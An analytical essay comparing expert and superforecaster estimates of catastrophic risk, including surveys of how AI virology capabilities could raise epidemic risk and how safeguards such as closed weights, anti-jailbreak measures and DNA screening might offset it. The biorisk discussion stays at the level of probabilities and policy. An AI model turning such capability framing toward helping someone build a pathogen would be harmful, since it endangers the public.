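Policy conclusions can depend on these few answers. Clancy weighed the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger that it lets people build new pathogens. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Faster science is worthwhile under the superforecasters' forecasts unless one values the distant future extremely highly, but under the experts' forecasts, one version of his model implies that science should not be sped up if the future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecasts.

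### How far argument closed the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months of discussion, neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the opening and closing surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. The same pattern held among people who answered both surveys. However, the teams had not discussed that question, so it is a poor test of persuasion.

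Ideal reasoners should move closer together when they learn what the other side knows. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think participants instead looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

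The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowing about viruses is not a reason to raise an estimate of the risk of nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably reflects general views about how fragile civilization is.

The format may have been partly to blame. In the comments on that announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then forgetting the details by the time teammates gave feedback, often more than a week later. Another found written comment threads unsuited to such complicated subjects and wanted calls. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which meant many experts were no longer there to debate with.

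The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller project on AI risk with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried side, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

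### Did the experts anchor on the figures they saw?

Some critics think the high estimates came partly from the way the organizers asked. The background material for the question on extinction from AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median was 3%. The critics suspect that superforecasters were better at resisting anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

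In the institute's survey of the general public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were asked for odds. The difference may be partly due to the example probabilities shown with the question, not only to the format.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally on its announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee doubted that it was as large among the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed that the effect was probably smaller, but said it could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. Asking experts and superforecasters the same question in both formats would settle how large the effect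 is for them.

The objection has less direct support for the biological questions. The biorisk experts' combined estimate of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens was 1.01%. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 3.3% for a somewhat broader kind of catastrophe, and a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom was 2.05%. The experts therefore did not simply repeat well-known figures, but the percentage format could still have affected their answers. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might well write 1%, the experts' median for engineered pathogens, when asked for a percentage, and might write 1 in 100,000 when asked for odds.

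### Accuracy by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (out of 172, apparently counting each date as a separate question). The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

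Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining forecasts therefore mattered much more for short-run accuracy than choosing between generalists and specialists.

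Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
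| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes were not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all four. The evidence is therefore probably closer to what a single question would provide than to the 65 to 1 or so in the experts' favour that multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent.

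Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups were therefore equally accurate overall despite large differences on particular subjects. Forecasts of AI's effect on biological risk depend heavily on the pace of AI, which superforecasters predicted less accurately than experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress again when the institute later asked about a virology test.

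The resolved questions included some about bioweapons, but the institute's summary gives no separate score for biology. Such a score would reveal little about catastrophic risk because attacks are so rare. Questions on malaria deaths and new mRNA vaccines were also due to resolve in 2024. They test knowledge of public health and the drug industry, which is useful but quite different from judging what an attacker could do.

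The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. People often defend the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe by pointing to their accuracy on other questions. If that accuracy supported the low estimates, accurate participants in either group should have held different views about 2100 from inaccurate ones. Short-run accuracy in this tournament was therefore no reason to prefer either the lower or the higher estimates. The test is fairly weak, because 38 questions are not many and most participants were good forecasters to begin with, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

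Clancy prefers the superforecasters partly because people with lower estimates were better at predicting others' forecasts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because superforecasters tended to give low estimates and outnumbered experts, increasingly so as experts dropped out. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone who shared the majority's view could predict others' forecasts well without knowing more about the risk.

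### Newer panels of AI experts

In Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among AI experts and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly 35% and 31% respectively by that date.

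Here the superforecasters were more worried than the experts. A single plane crash could meet the threshold, and forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by errors in military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or the deliberate misuse of AI as a weapon, which would include biological attacks. In the 2022 tournament, too, superforecasters gave estimates close to or above the experts' for some of the smaller disasters, though their estimates for extinction were far lower. Superforecasters are known for giving low risk estimates mostly because of their forecasts about unprecedented events, and they may not be similarly unworried about an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

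LEAP also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. The corresponding forecasts for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100.

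LEAP's first wave asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the 23% answer for rapid progress by 2030 as the probability experts gave that scenario. But someone can expect 23% of a panel to choose a scenario without thinking it 23% likely, so the answers don't supply the probabilities needed to combine the conditional forecasts above into one estimate. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

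The panel is better suited to questions about AI than about disease because its experts include no group of biologists. Some of the 119 policy specialists may work on biosecurity, but the institute did not select them for it. An institute staff member said in the comments on the LEAP announcement that it usually studies particular risks in separate projects so that it can recruit people who know the subject well.

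LEAP's superforecasters have changed their minds about AI. Panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 in the first wave, in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 among people who answered both times. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. For example, their median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

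Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They expected the longest tasks that AI could complete at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR, the organization that runs the test, reported on 8 May, while the survey was still open, that a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

A survey of experts alone produced much higher estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

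Most of the apparent disagreement between these figures and the LEAP experts' 0.08% to 1% by 2030 comes from the definition of "catastrophic", which in this survey could mean a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or severe intangible harm to civilization. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is a closer match, and the experts' answers to it imply about a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of 62%).

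### The RAND crowd forecast

Since February 2025, forecasters on RAND's public forecasting site have been estimating the chance of a catastrophe caused by bioengineering before 2030. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) covers major outbreaks among people, animals or plants, whether the release is accidental or deliberate. The pathogen must be engineered, so a natural virus that escapes from a laboratory doesn't count. In late 2025 their forecast was 7%.

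A 7% risk over the four remaining years is about 1.8% a year, around 45 times the yearly risk implied by the superforecasters' 2022 forecast for an engineered pathogen that kills 1% of humanity before 2030. However, the RAND question covers far smaller events, and one forecaster complained on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site that the announcement of a new plant disease outbreak might resolve it. Companies and universities already engineer plants on a large scale, so crop disease could account for much of the 7%.

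The same forecaster thought a weapon was the least likely cause and an accident at a research laboratory the most likely, perhaps involving an influenza virus with one altered gene. The RAND Forecasting Initiative commenter also admitted to limited knowledge of the subject and noted that there is no historical base rate. Individual forecasts varied widely too. One person on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site gave 50%, which may have meant "I don't know".

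RAND also asks its crowd for simpler numbers. Its researchers want to estimate how many people in the world, excluding those working for states, could cause a pandemic. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, forecasters predict how many people will earn US doctorates in microbiology and immunology between 2026 and 2030, and how much early funding biotechnology startups will receive. RAND's specialists decide how to use these forecasts in the larger estimate, and RAND can check them against published figures within a few years.

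## A survey of epidemic risk under different AI capabilities

Participants in the tournaments and panels described so far mostly estimated how likely a disaster is. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked how that likelihood would change if AI became good at particular tasks in biology. They surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Each person first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which LLMs had reached some level of performance, and for others in which governments and AI companies had adopted safeguards.

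### The experts and the scenarios

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had a doctorate (78%), and the most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

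This is a much larger group than the seven biorisk experts who finished the 2022 tournament, but recruitment may still have favoured some views. People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity usually already think the danger deserves attention, whereas the head of a molecular biology laboratory may hardly have thought about it. The institute invited the superforecasters because of their results in geopolitical tournaments.

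In the scenario that attracted the most attention, forecasters assumed that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 showed AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. They then estimated the epidemic risk for 2028, which leaves about two years for people to adopt the technology, misuse it or guard against it. Another scenario concerned long written answers to questions about creating biological threats.

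The forecasters also considered scenarios in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus. These scenarios relate much more directly to the danger than a test score does, because they describe what people can do in a laboratory.

### The median estimates

The table gives the median expert's estimate for 2028. The last column converts it into the average time between epidemics if the risk stayed at that level, only to make small percentages easier to compare.

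| Assumption | Yearly risk | One epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

Some of the other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. This fits the 2022 tournament, where the two groups disagreed much less about smaller disasters than about extinction.

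A fivefold increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1.2 percentage points. Since the survey counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, this means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, and many more if such epidemics typically kill far more than 100,000.

It is odd that experts raised their risk estimates more for AI success on a written virology test than for half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. The influenza scenario ought to be worse if experts were thinking only about what AI lets attackers do. But the difference is small and may mean nothing. The median of 46 answers is the midpoint between the 23rd and 24th, so 1.25% could come from one expert's 1% and another's 1.5%. Or experts may have seen success on the virology test as a sign of progress well beyond virology.

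### Disagreement within each group

The Forecasting Research Institute published each expert median with a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far the median might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. By the standard method, the interval for 46 people runs from about the 17th lowest answer to the 30th, which leaves out the 16 lowest and the 16 highest. For 22 superforecasters, it runs from about the 7th to the 16th. The interval can therefore be narrow even if a third of the group thinks the danger is negligible and another third thinks it is severe.

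The range of answers in the institute's later survey, by Parry and colleagues, better shows the disagreement, though that survey pooled three groups and used a slightly broader definition of an epidemic. If people at the two ends of its interquartile range accepted a fivefold increase, the lower estimate would rise from 0.005% to 0.025% and the higher from 1% to 5%. The lower estimate would still be a twelfth of what the median forecaster gave with no such assumption about AI. A government that consulted one forecaster from each end would learn that AI matters to both, but this would not help it decide how much to spend on the problem.

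Most of this disagreement probably lies within the groups. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his own model of one kind of attack. The Forecasting Research Institute had recommended the superforecasters for their high-quality responses in the survey by Williams and colleagues. The uncertainty within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups, and in several cases two people's 90% ranges did not overlap.

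Eleven people are too few to measure the gap between the groups precisely. But all of them had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, which would tend to make their answers more similar, and they still disagreed. Respondents to the larger survey hadn't seen the estimates or the reasoning, so they had less reason to agree with one another.

### Has the risk risen to 1.5%?

The forecasters answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. They did not know that Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study who works at the pandemic-prevention organization SecureBio, was already testing whether AI systems could match the top team of virologists. By April, OpenAI's o3 model had done so, years before most of the forecasters expected any model to. TIME headlined its story "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict."

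The median expert estimated that the risk in 2028 would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI has now passed it. The estimate does not apply to 2025. It is harder to say whether experts should now give 1.5% for 2028.

A single forecaster's estimates with and without the milestone have to average out to the overall one, a rule known as the law of total probability. Let E be an epidemic in 2028 and M the event that AI reaches the milestone by early 2026. Then

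P(E) = P(M) × P(E given M) + P(not M) × P(E given not M)

Suppose one person gave both of the median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the milestone. If that person thought the milestone had a 10% chance, the equation becomes

0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × P(E given not M)

and the risk without the milestone must be about 0.17%. The table repeats the calculation for other chances.

| Chance of the milestone | Risk without it | Risk with it, as a multiple of the risk without it |
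|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | undefined |

The table stops at 20% because a higher chance of the milestone would make the risk without it negative. Someone who gave the milestone a 50% chance, and put the risk at 1.5% if it happened, would have to put the overall risk at 0.75% or more. But the medians are consistent for someone who expected the milestone after 2030 and so thought it unlikely by early 2026.

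The 0.17% risk "without it" includes cases where AI fails the test in early 2026 but passes it a year later, well before the end of 2028, since the equation counts these as "not M". It therefore isn't the risk in a world where AI never gains the virology capability. Part of the difference between 0.17% and 1.5% may come from having the capability for two years instead of one, or from the chance that it doesn't arrive in time to affect the risk.

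A forecaster who learned only that M had happened would have to move to 1.5%, but people also learned when it happened and which model had passed. The milestone arrived about a year before the date in the scenario. That is a reason to go above 1.5%, because AI seems to be advancing faster than the scenario assumed and more people will have had access to the capability by 2028. But a forecaster who had pictured a far more powerful system, able to plan a whole project and guide a beginner through it, could look at o3's other abilities and reasonably settle below 1.5%.

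Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after August 2025, several months after o3 matched the virologists. If the earlier conditional forecasts had carried over, the median would have been near 1.5%, or higher given the broader definition. It was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after a laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. The samples were different, and some of the later respondents may not have heard about the virology result, but there is no sign in the survey that forecasters in general had raised their estimates fivefold. TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a much better test.

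### Why group medians can mislead

Each of the three invented forecasters below obeys the equation, apart from rounding, but their medians don't.

| | Chance of the milestone | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Forecaster C | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

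The medians for the overall risk and the risk with the milestone match the survey's, but the median chance of the milestone is 40%, twice the most that a single consistent forecaster with those answers could give. So medians that don't fit the equation don't by themselves show that any expert was inconsistent.

The example also shows that a fivefold rise in the median isn't enough to support TIME's statement that the average expert said the risk would jump fivefold. Forecaster A would raise the estimate by a third if the milestone arrived, B by two thirds, and C about tenfold. The typical increase is therefore about 1.7-fold, even though the median estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. With other numbers, the typical increase could be more than fivefold. To measure how much a typical expert thinks the capability matters, researchers should calculate each person's increase and then take the median.

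Averaging the answers instead of taking medians wouldn't solve the problem. A group's average risk depends on whether the people who think the milestone is likely also think it is dangerous, and separate averages don't show that.

The scenarios can't simply be combined, either. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached the milestone for long written answers about biological threats. But if two milestones each raise the risk fivefold on their own, reaching both doesn't necessarily raise it 25-fold. The same models tend to do well on both tests, so a forecaster who already knows one result should be less surprised by the other and may barely change the estimate. The estimates can be multiplied only if each capability raises the risk by the same factor whether or not the other is present, and the survey's separate medians don't show that.

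### Causal and evidential readings

A forecaster can read "What is the risk if AI passes the virology test?" in two ways. On a causal reading, the forecaster estimates how much the ability to troubleshoot virology would add to the risk if everything else stayed as expected. On an evidential reading, the forecaster estimates the risk given that AI has passed, which includes considering what passing suggests about AI progress in general. Faster progress could make an epidemic more likely in ways unrelated to virology, for example if AI could also help an attacker plan and avoid detection.

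This effect alone could produce the survey's numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case the risk in 2028 is 1.8%, and a 90% chance that it is slow, in which case the risk is 0.13%. AI passes the virology test early in 80% of the fast cases and 2% of the slow ones, but passing it makes no difference to the risk. The overall risk is

0.1 × 1.8% + 0.9 × 0.13% ≈ 0.3%

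If AI does pass, the chance that progress is fast rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

and the risk rises to

0.82 × 1.8% + 0.18 × 0.13% ≈ 1.5%

This forecaster would give the same two answers as the survey's medians while believing that skill in virology adds nothing to the danger.

The distinction matters to an AI company deciding whether to remove virology from a model's training data. If the 1.5% is causal, a model that fails the test because it never learned the subject is much safer. If it is mostly evidential, the company would have removed a warning sign without reducing the risk. A government that only wants to gauge the risk can use the figure as evidence, whatever the cause.

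The published results don't distinguish between the two readings. Several capabilities raised the median by similar amounts, as one would expect if experts treated each as a sign of the same general progress. But they could equally have thought that each capability removes an obstacle of about the same size, or just written 1% or 1.5% whenever a scenario sounded worrying. The slightly lower figure for the influenza scenario is also easier to explain on the evidential reading, but it could be noise.

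McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI, and looked for those whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk of extinction. The answer to a question can be strong evidence about that risk even if the event it asks about has no influence on whether extinction occurs.

Righetti, who also worked on the survey, comes closer to the causal answer. His model starts from a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus, together with help in planning an attack. He then changes only the quantities he thinks these abilities would affect, such as how many people could succeed and how many would try. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The increase looks similar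 to the survey's, but the event is different, since he counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths and excludes those caused by states and larger organizations. His figures also depend heavily on judgment, so the similarity is weak evidence that the survey's respondents were thinking causally.

Surveyors could separate the readings by asking about a model that passes only because its developer gave it unusually thorough training in virology, while AI in general advances no faster than the forecaster expected. The difference between the answers to this question and the original question would show how much of the increase comes from the news about AI progress.

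### The estimated effect of safeguards

As safeguards on AI models, forecasters in the survey assumed that frontier models had to be proprietary, with closed weights, and that measures against jailbreaking were in place. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who can download them can run the model privately and try to strip out its refusals. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by disguising the purpose. As a safeguard in biology, forecasters assumed that major economies required companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check both the customer and the sequence.

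In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, both sets of safeguards together cut the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about 90% of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added. In the scenario where AI enables 10% of non-experts to do so, the safeguards also brought the risk close to the baseline.

Comparing the risk under safeguards with the baseline makes the safeguards look a little more specific to AI than they are. Screening would also stop some people who don't use AI, so it should lower the 0.3% baseline too. If it cut the baseline to 0.2%, for example, half of the remaining 0.4% would still come from AI. The median expert's answer is therefore compatible with safeguards that leave a fair amount of the risk added by AI and offset it by reducing other risks.

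The 0.4% may also partly reflect other features of a world in which governments adopt such rules. Countries that agree to screen every DNA order probably also watch for unusual outbreaks, keep vaccines in stock and investigate suspicious laboratories. Forecasters who imagine the rules may imagine these measures too, and so credit the safeguards with more than they would achieve alone. They could instead underestimate the safeguards if they assume that governments will act only after a serious attempted attack, because the rules would then be a sign of danger.

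The package is quite demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings mentions the measures against jailbreaking and the screening but omits keeping model weights closed, which may be the hardest part to achieve. A rule on future models wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and a rule that covers only some countries would leave developers elsewhere free to publish theirs.

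Screening has been weaker in practice than in the scenario. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a review of US policy, reports that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promoted checks on customers and orders, but for decades the checks were largely voluntary and had no binding enforcement. The Biden administration then made federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, and an executive order from the Trump administration called for stronger enforcement and broader coverage.

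A funding condition binds researchers who depend on federal grants, but someone paying privately can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. For their 0.4% estimate, the experts assumed that every major economy legally required the suppliers themselves to screen.

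## Forecasts of AI performance on a virology test

Survey respondents also predicted when AI would reach each capability. Their forecasts for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) proved wrong within months, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the best of five teams of virologists. How bad a mistake this was depends partly on how well virologists do on the test, and their scores surprised even the people who built it.

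### How the test works

SecureBio recruited virologists who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six, according to its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary from the Center for AI Safety, which published the test with SecureBio, gives the number of virologists as 57. That count may leave out people whose questions SecureBio rejected.

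Each question describes an experiment, and the person or model taking the test has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover standard methods useful for both beneficial and harmful work on viruses. SecureBio left out general cell biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Each question in the multiple-choice version has four to ten statements, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A test-taker gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

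To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions from areas they considered their specialties, leaving out any they had helped write or review. The virologists could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Compared with each virologist on only the questions that person had answered, o3 outscored 94% of them.

The strict scoring makes fairly small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose that a question has six statements and that someone judges each of them correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting credit is

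q⁶

A score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging 78% of the statements correctly, and 43.8% to judging 87% correctly. These figures are only illustrative because real questions vary in length and difficulty, but o3 probably didn't know twice as much virology as the virologists.

The answer key is partly a matter of opinion, because each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and a virologist with an unusual but effective method could lose marks. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it. Its explanation is that the models have learned the views of many specialists from papers, online forums and patents. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and it isn't obvious which were right.

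### The comparison with teams

Virologists rarely have to solve such problems alone. The SecureBio virologist who described the test recalled showing colleagues pictures of cells and pages from a lab notebook, and asking several of them what to try next. A fairer comparison would therefore let the virologists consult each other.

In March 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant for a study comparing AI with teams of experts. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) explains that comparing AI with teams as well as individuals helps put a new model's abilities in context. Williams and colleagues write that they ran the comparison because of the survey's findings on epidemic risk. By April 2025 the comparison had shown that o3 matched the best of the five teams.

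The timing matters for judging the forecasters, who had to predict when AI would reach the level of a top team before the study had measured that level. SecureBio didn't publish the scores of individual virologists and AI models until April 2025. The first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024, about ten months before the survey began. As *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* points out, publicly available models had overtaken the experts many months before anyone could confirm it.

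### What the forecasters expected

Both experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey in about 2030 or later, and most experts thought 2030 to 2040 likely. The median respondent's date for the virology test was after 2030, which was too late by about five years or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give separate dates for the two groups, so it doesn't show which group was closer.

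Separate dates would reveal less than one might hope. The institute's chart shows each forecaster's median date, the point by which they thought the chances were even, and someone who names 2031 has not ruled out 2025. Suppose a forecaster gave even odds of the milestone within six years and thought it equally likely to arrive in any month until it did. The chance of it arriving within three months of the survey would be

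1 − 0.5^(0.25/6) ≈ 2.8%

For someone who gave even odds within ten years, the chance of such an early arrival would be 1.7%. The early arrival favours the first forecaster over the second by only about 1.6 to 1, even though their median dates are four years apart. Both should have been very surprised. But the 68 people surprised by this event could all have made the same wrong assumption, so their surprise is much weaker evidence of poor judgment than 68 separate mistakes would be.

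Williams and colleagues are less sure about the milestone for long written answers, but they think AI has probably reached it too. Such answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones because someone has to decide what counts as a good enough answer. This second wrong forecast adds little evidence about the forecasters, since they could have been wrong about both milestones for the same reason.

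### Why they expected it so late

Many virologists had little experience with the models. SecureBio asked some who had worked on the test whether an LLM that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all of them expected large gains, yet none used LLMs in their work. The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions*, a study of how to govern AI in the life sciences, were sceptical about how well AI performed in their own research. They doubted even more that general-purpose models could help novices plan experiments in detail. Many said their views might change as they became more familiar with the technology.

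Unfamiliarity with AI models is a less convincing explanation for the survey as a whole. Some of the experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and it would be surprising if most of them had never tried a recent model. Using one might not have helped much either, because a virologist can tell whether a model gives good advice on a particular problem, but not whether it gives better advice than most other virologists would.

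Forecasters may instead have relied on an outdated idea of how good the models were. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled over that period, and by the end o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists, so the best model in late 2022 must have scored less than half as high as they did. A forecaster who judged chatbots by their performance then and assumed slow progress since could easily have expected a wait of many years. Extending the actual trend would have led to a much shorter estimate, but Justen's results came out only after the survey.

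People who work in laboratories would also naturally doubt that a model can learn their craft from text. SecureBio designed the test around tacit knowledge, but apparently enough of it had been written down for the models to learn it. This doubt can't fully explain the underestimates, however, because both groups also underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament on mathematics and other general tests, which didn't require laboratory knowledge. A general tendency to underestimate AI would explain both errors.

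The forecasters may also have been wrong about the virologists. If each of five team members independently knows the answer to 22% of the questions, and the team always recognizes a correct answer when one of them has it, the team's score will be

1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71%

Since o3 matched the best team and scored 43.8% on the whole test, that team probably scored far below 71%. Colleagues tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and a confident member can talk the others out of the right answer. A forecaster who imagined a nearly ideal team would have greatly overestimated the score AI needed to match, and so could have given a late date despite predicting AI's progress quite well.

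This probably explains only part of the error. The highest score SecureBio had observed rose by 14 points between April 2025 and September 2026, and at that pace a model would reach 71% in early 2028. A forecaster who greatly overrated the teams would therefore still have had to underestimate AI to predict a date after 2030, though nobody could have known that pace at the time of the survey.

The institute's summary also describes the milestone inconsistently, as matching the top team in the text but outperforming it in a caption. If respondents had the stricter version in mind, o3 may not have met it. Either way, the size of the error changes little, because a model that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored eight points higher than o3.

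A follow-up survey could separate most of these explanations by asking forecasters to predict both the best team's score and the best AI model's score in each of the next several years. People who overrated the teams would predict too high a team score, and people who underestimated AI would predict too low a model score. Researchers could also tell half the sample how current models perform before they answer. If their forecasts were much earlier than the other half's, lack of information was probably to blame. If they accepted the current scores and still expected slow progress, the problem would be how they extrapolate.

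The existing survey could also roughly test the idea that laboratory experience makes people too sceptical. About 35 of the 46 experts reported expertise in laboratory biology, and the other 11 only in biosecurity. If those with laboratory expertise gave clearly later dates, that would support the idea, although with only 11 people in the other group, one or two unusual answers could affect the comparison.

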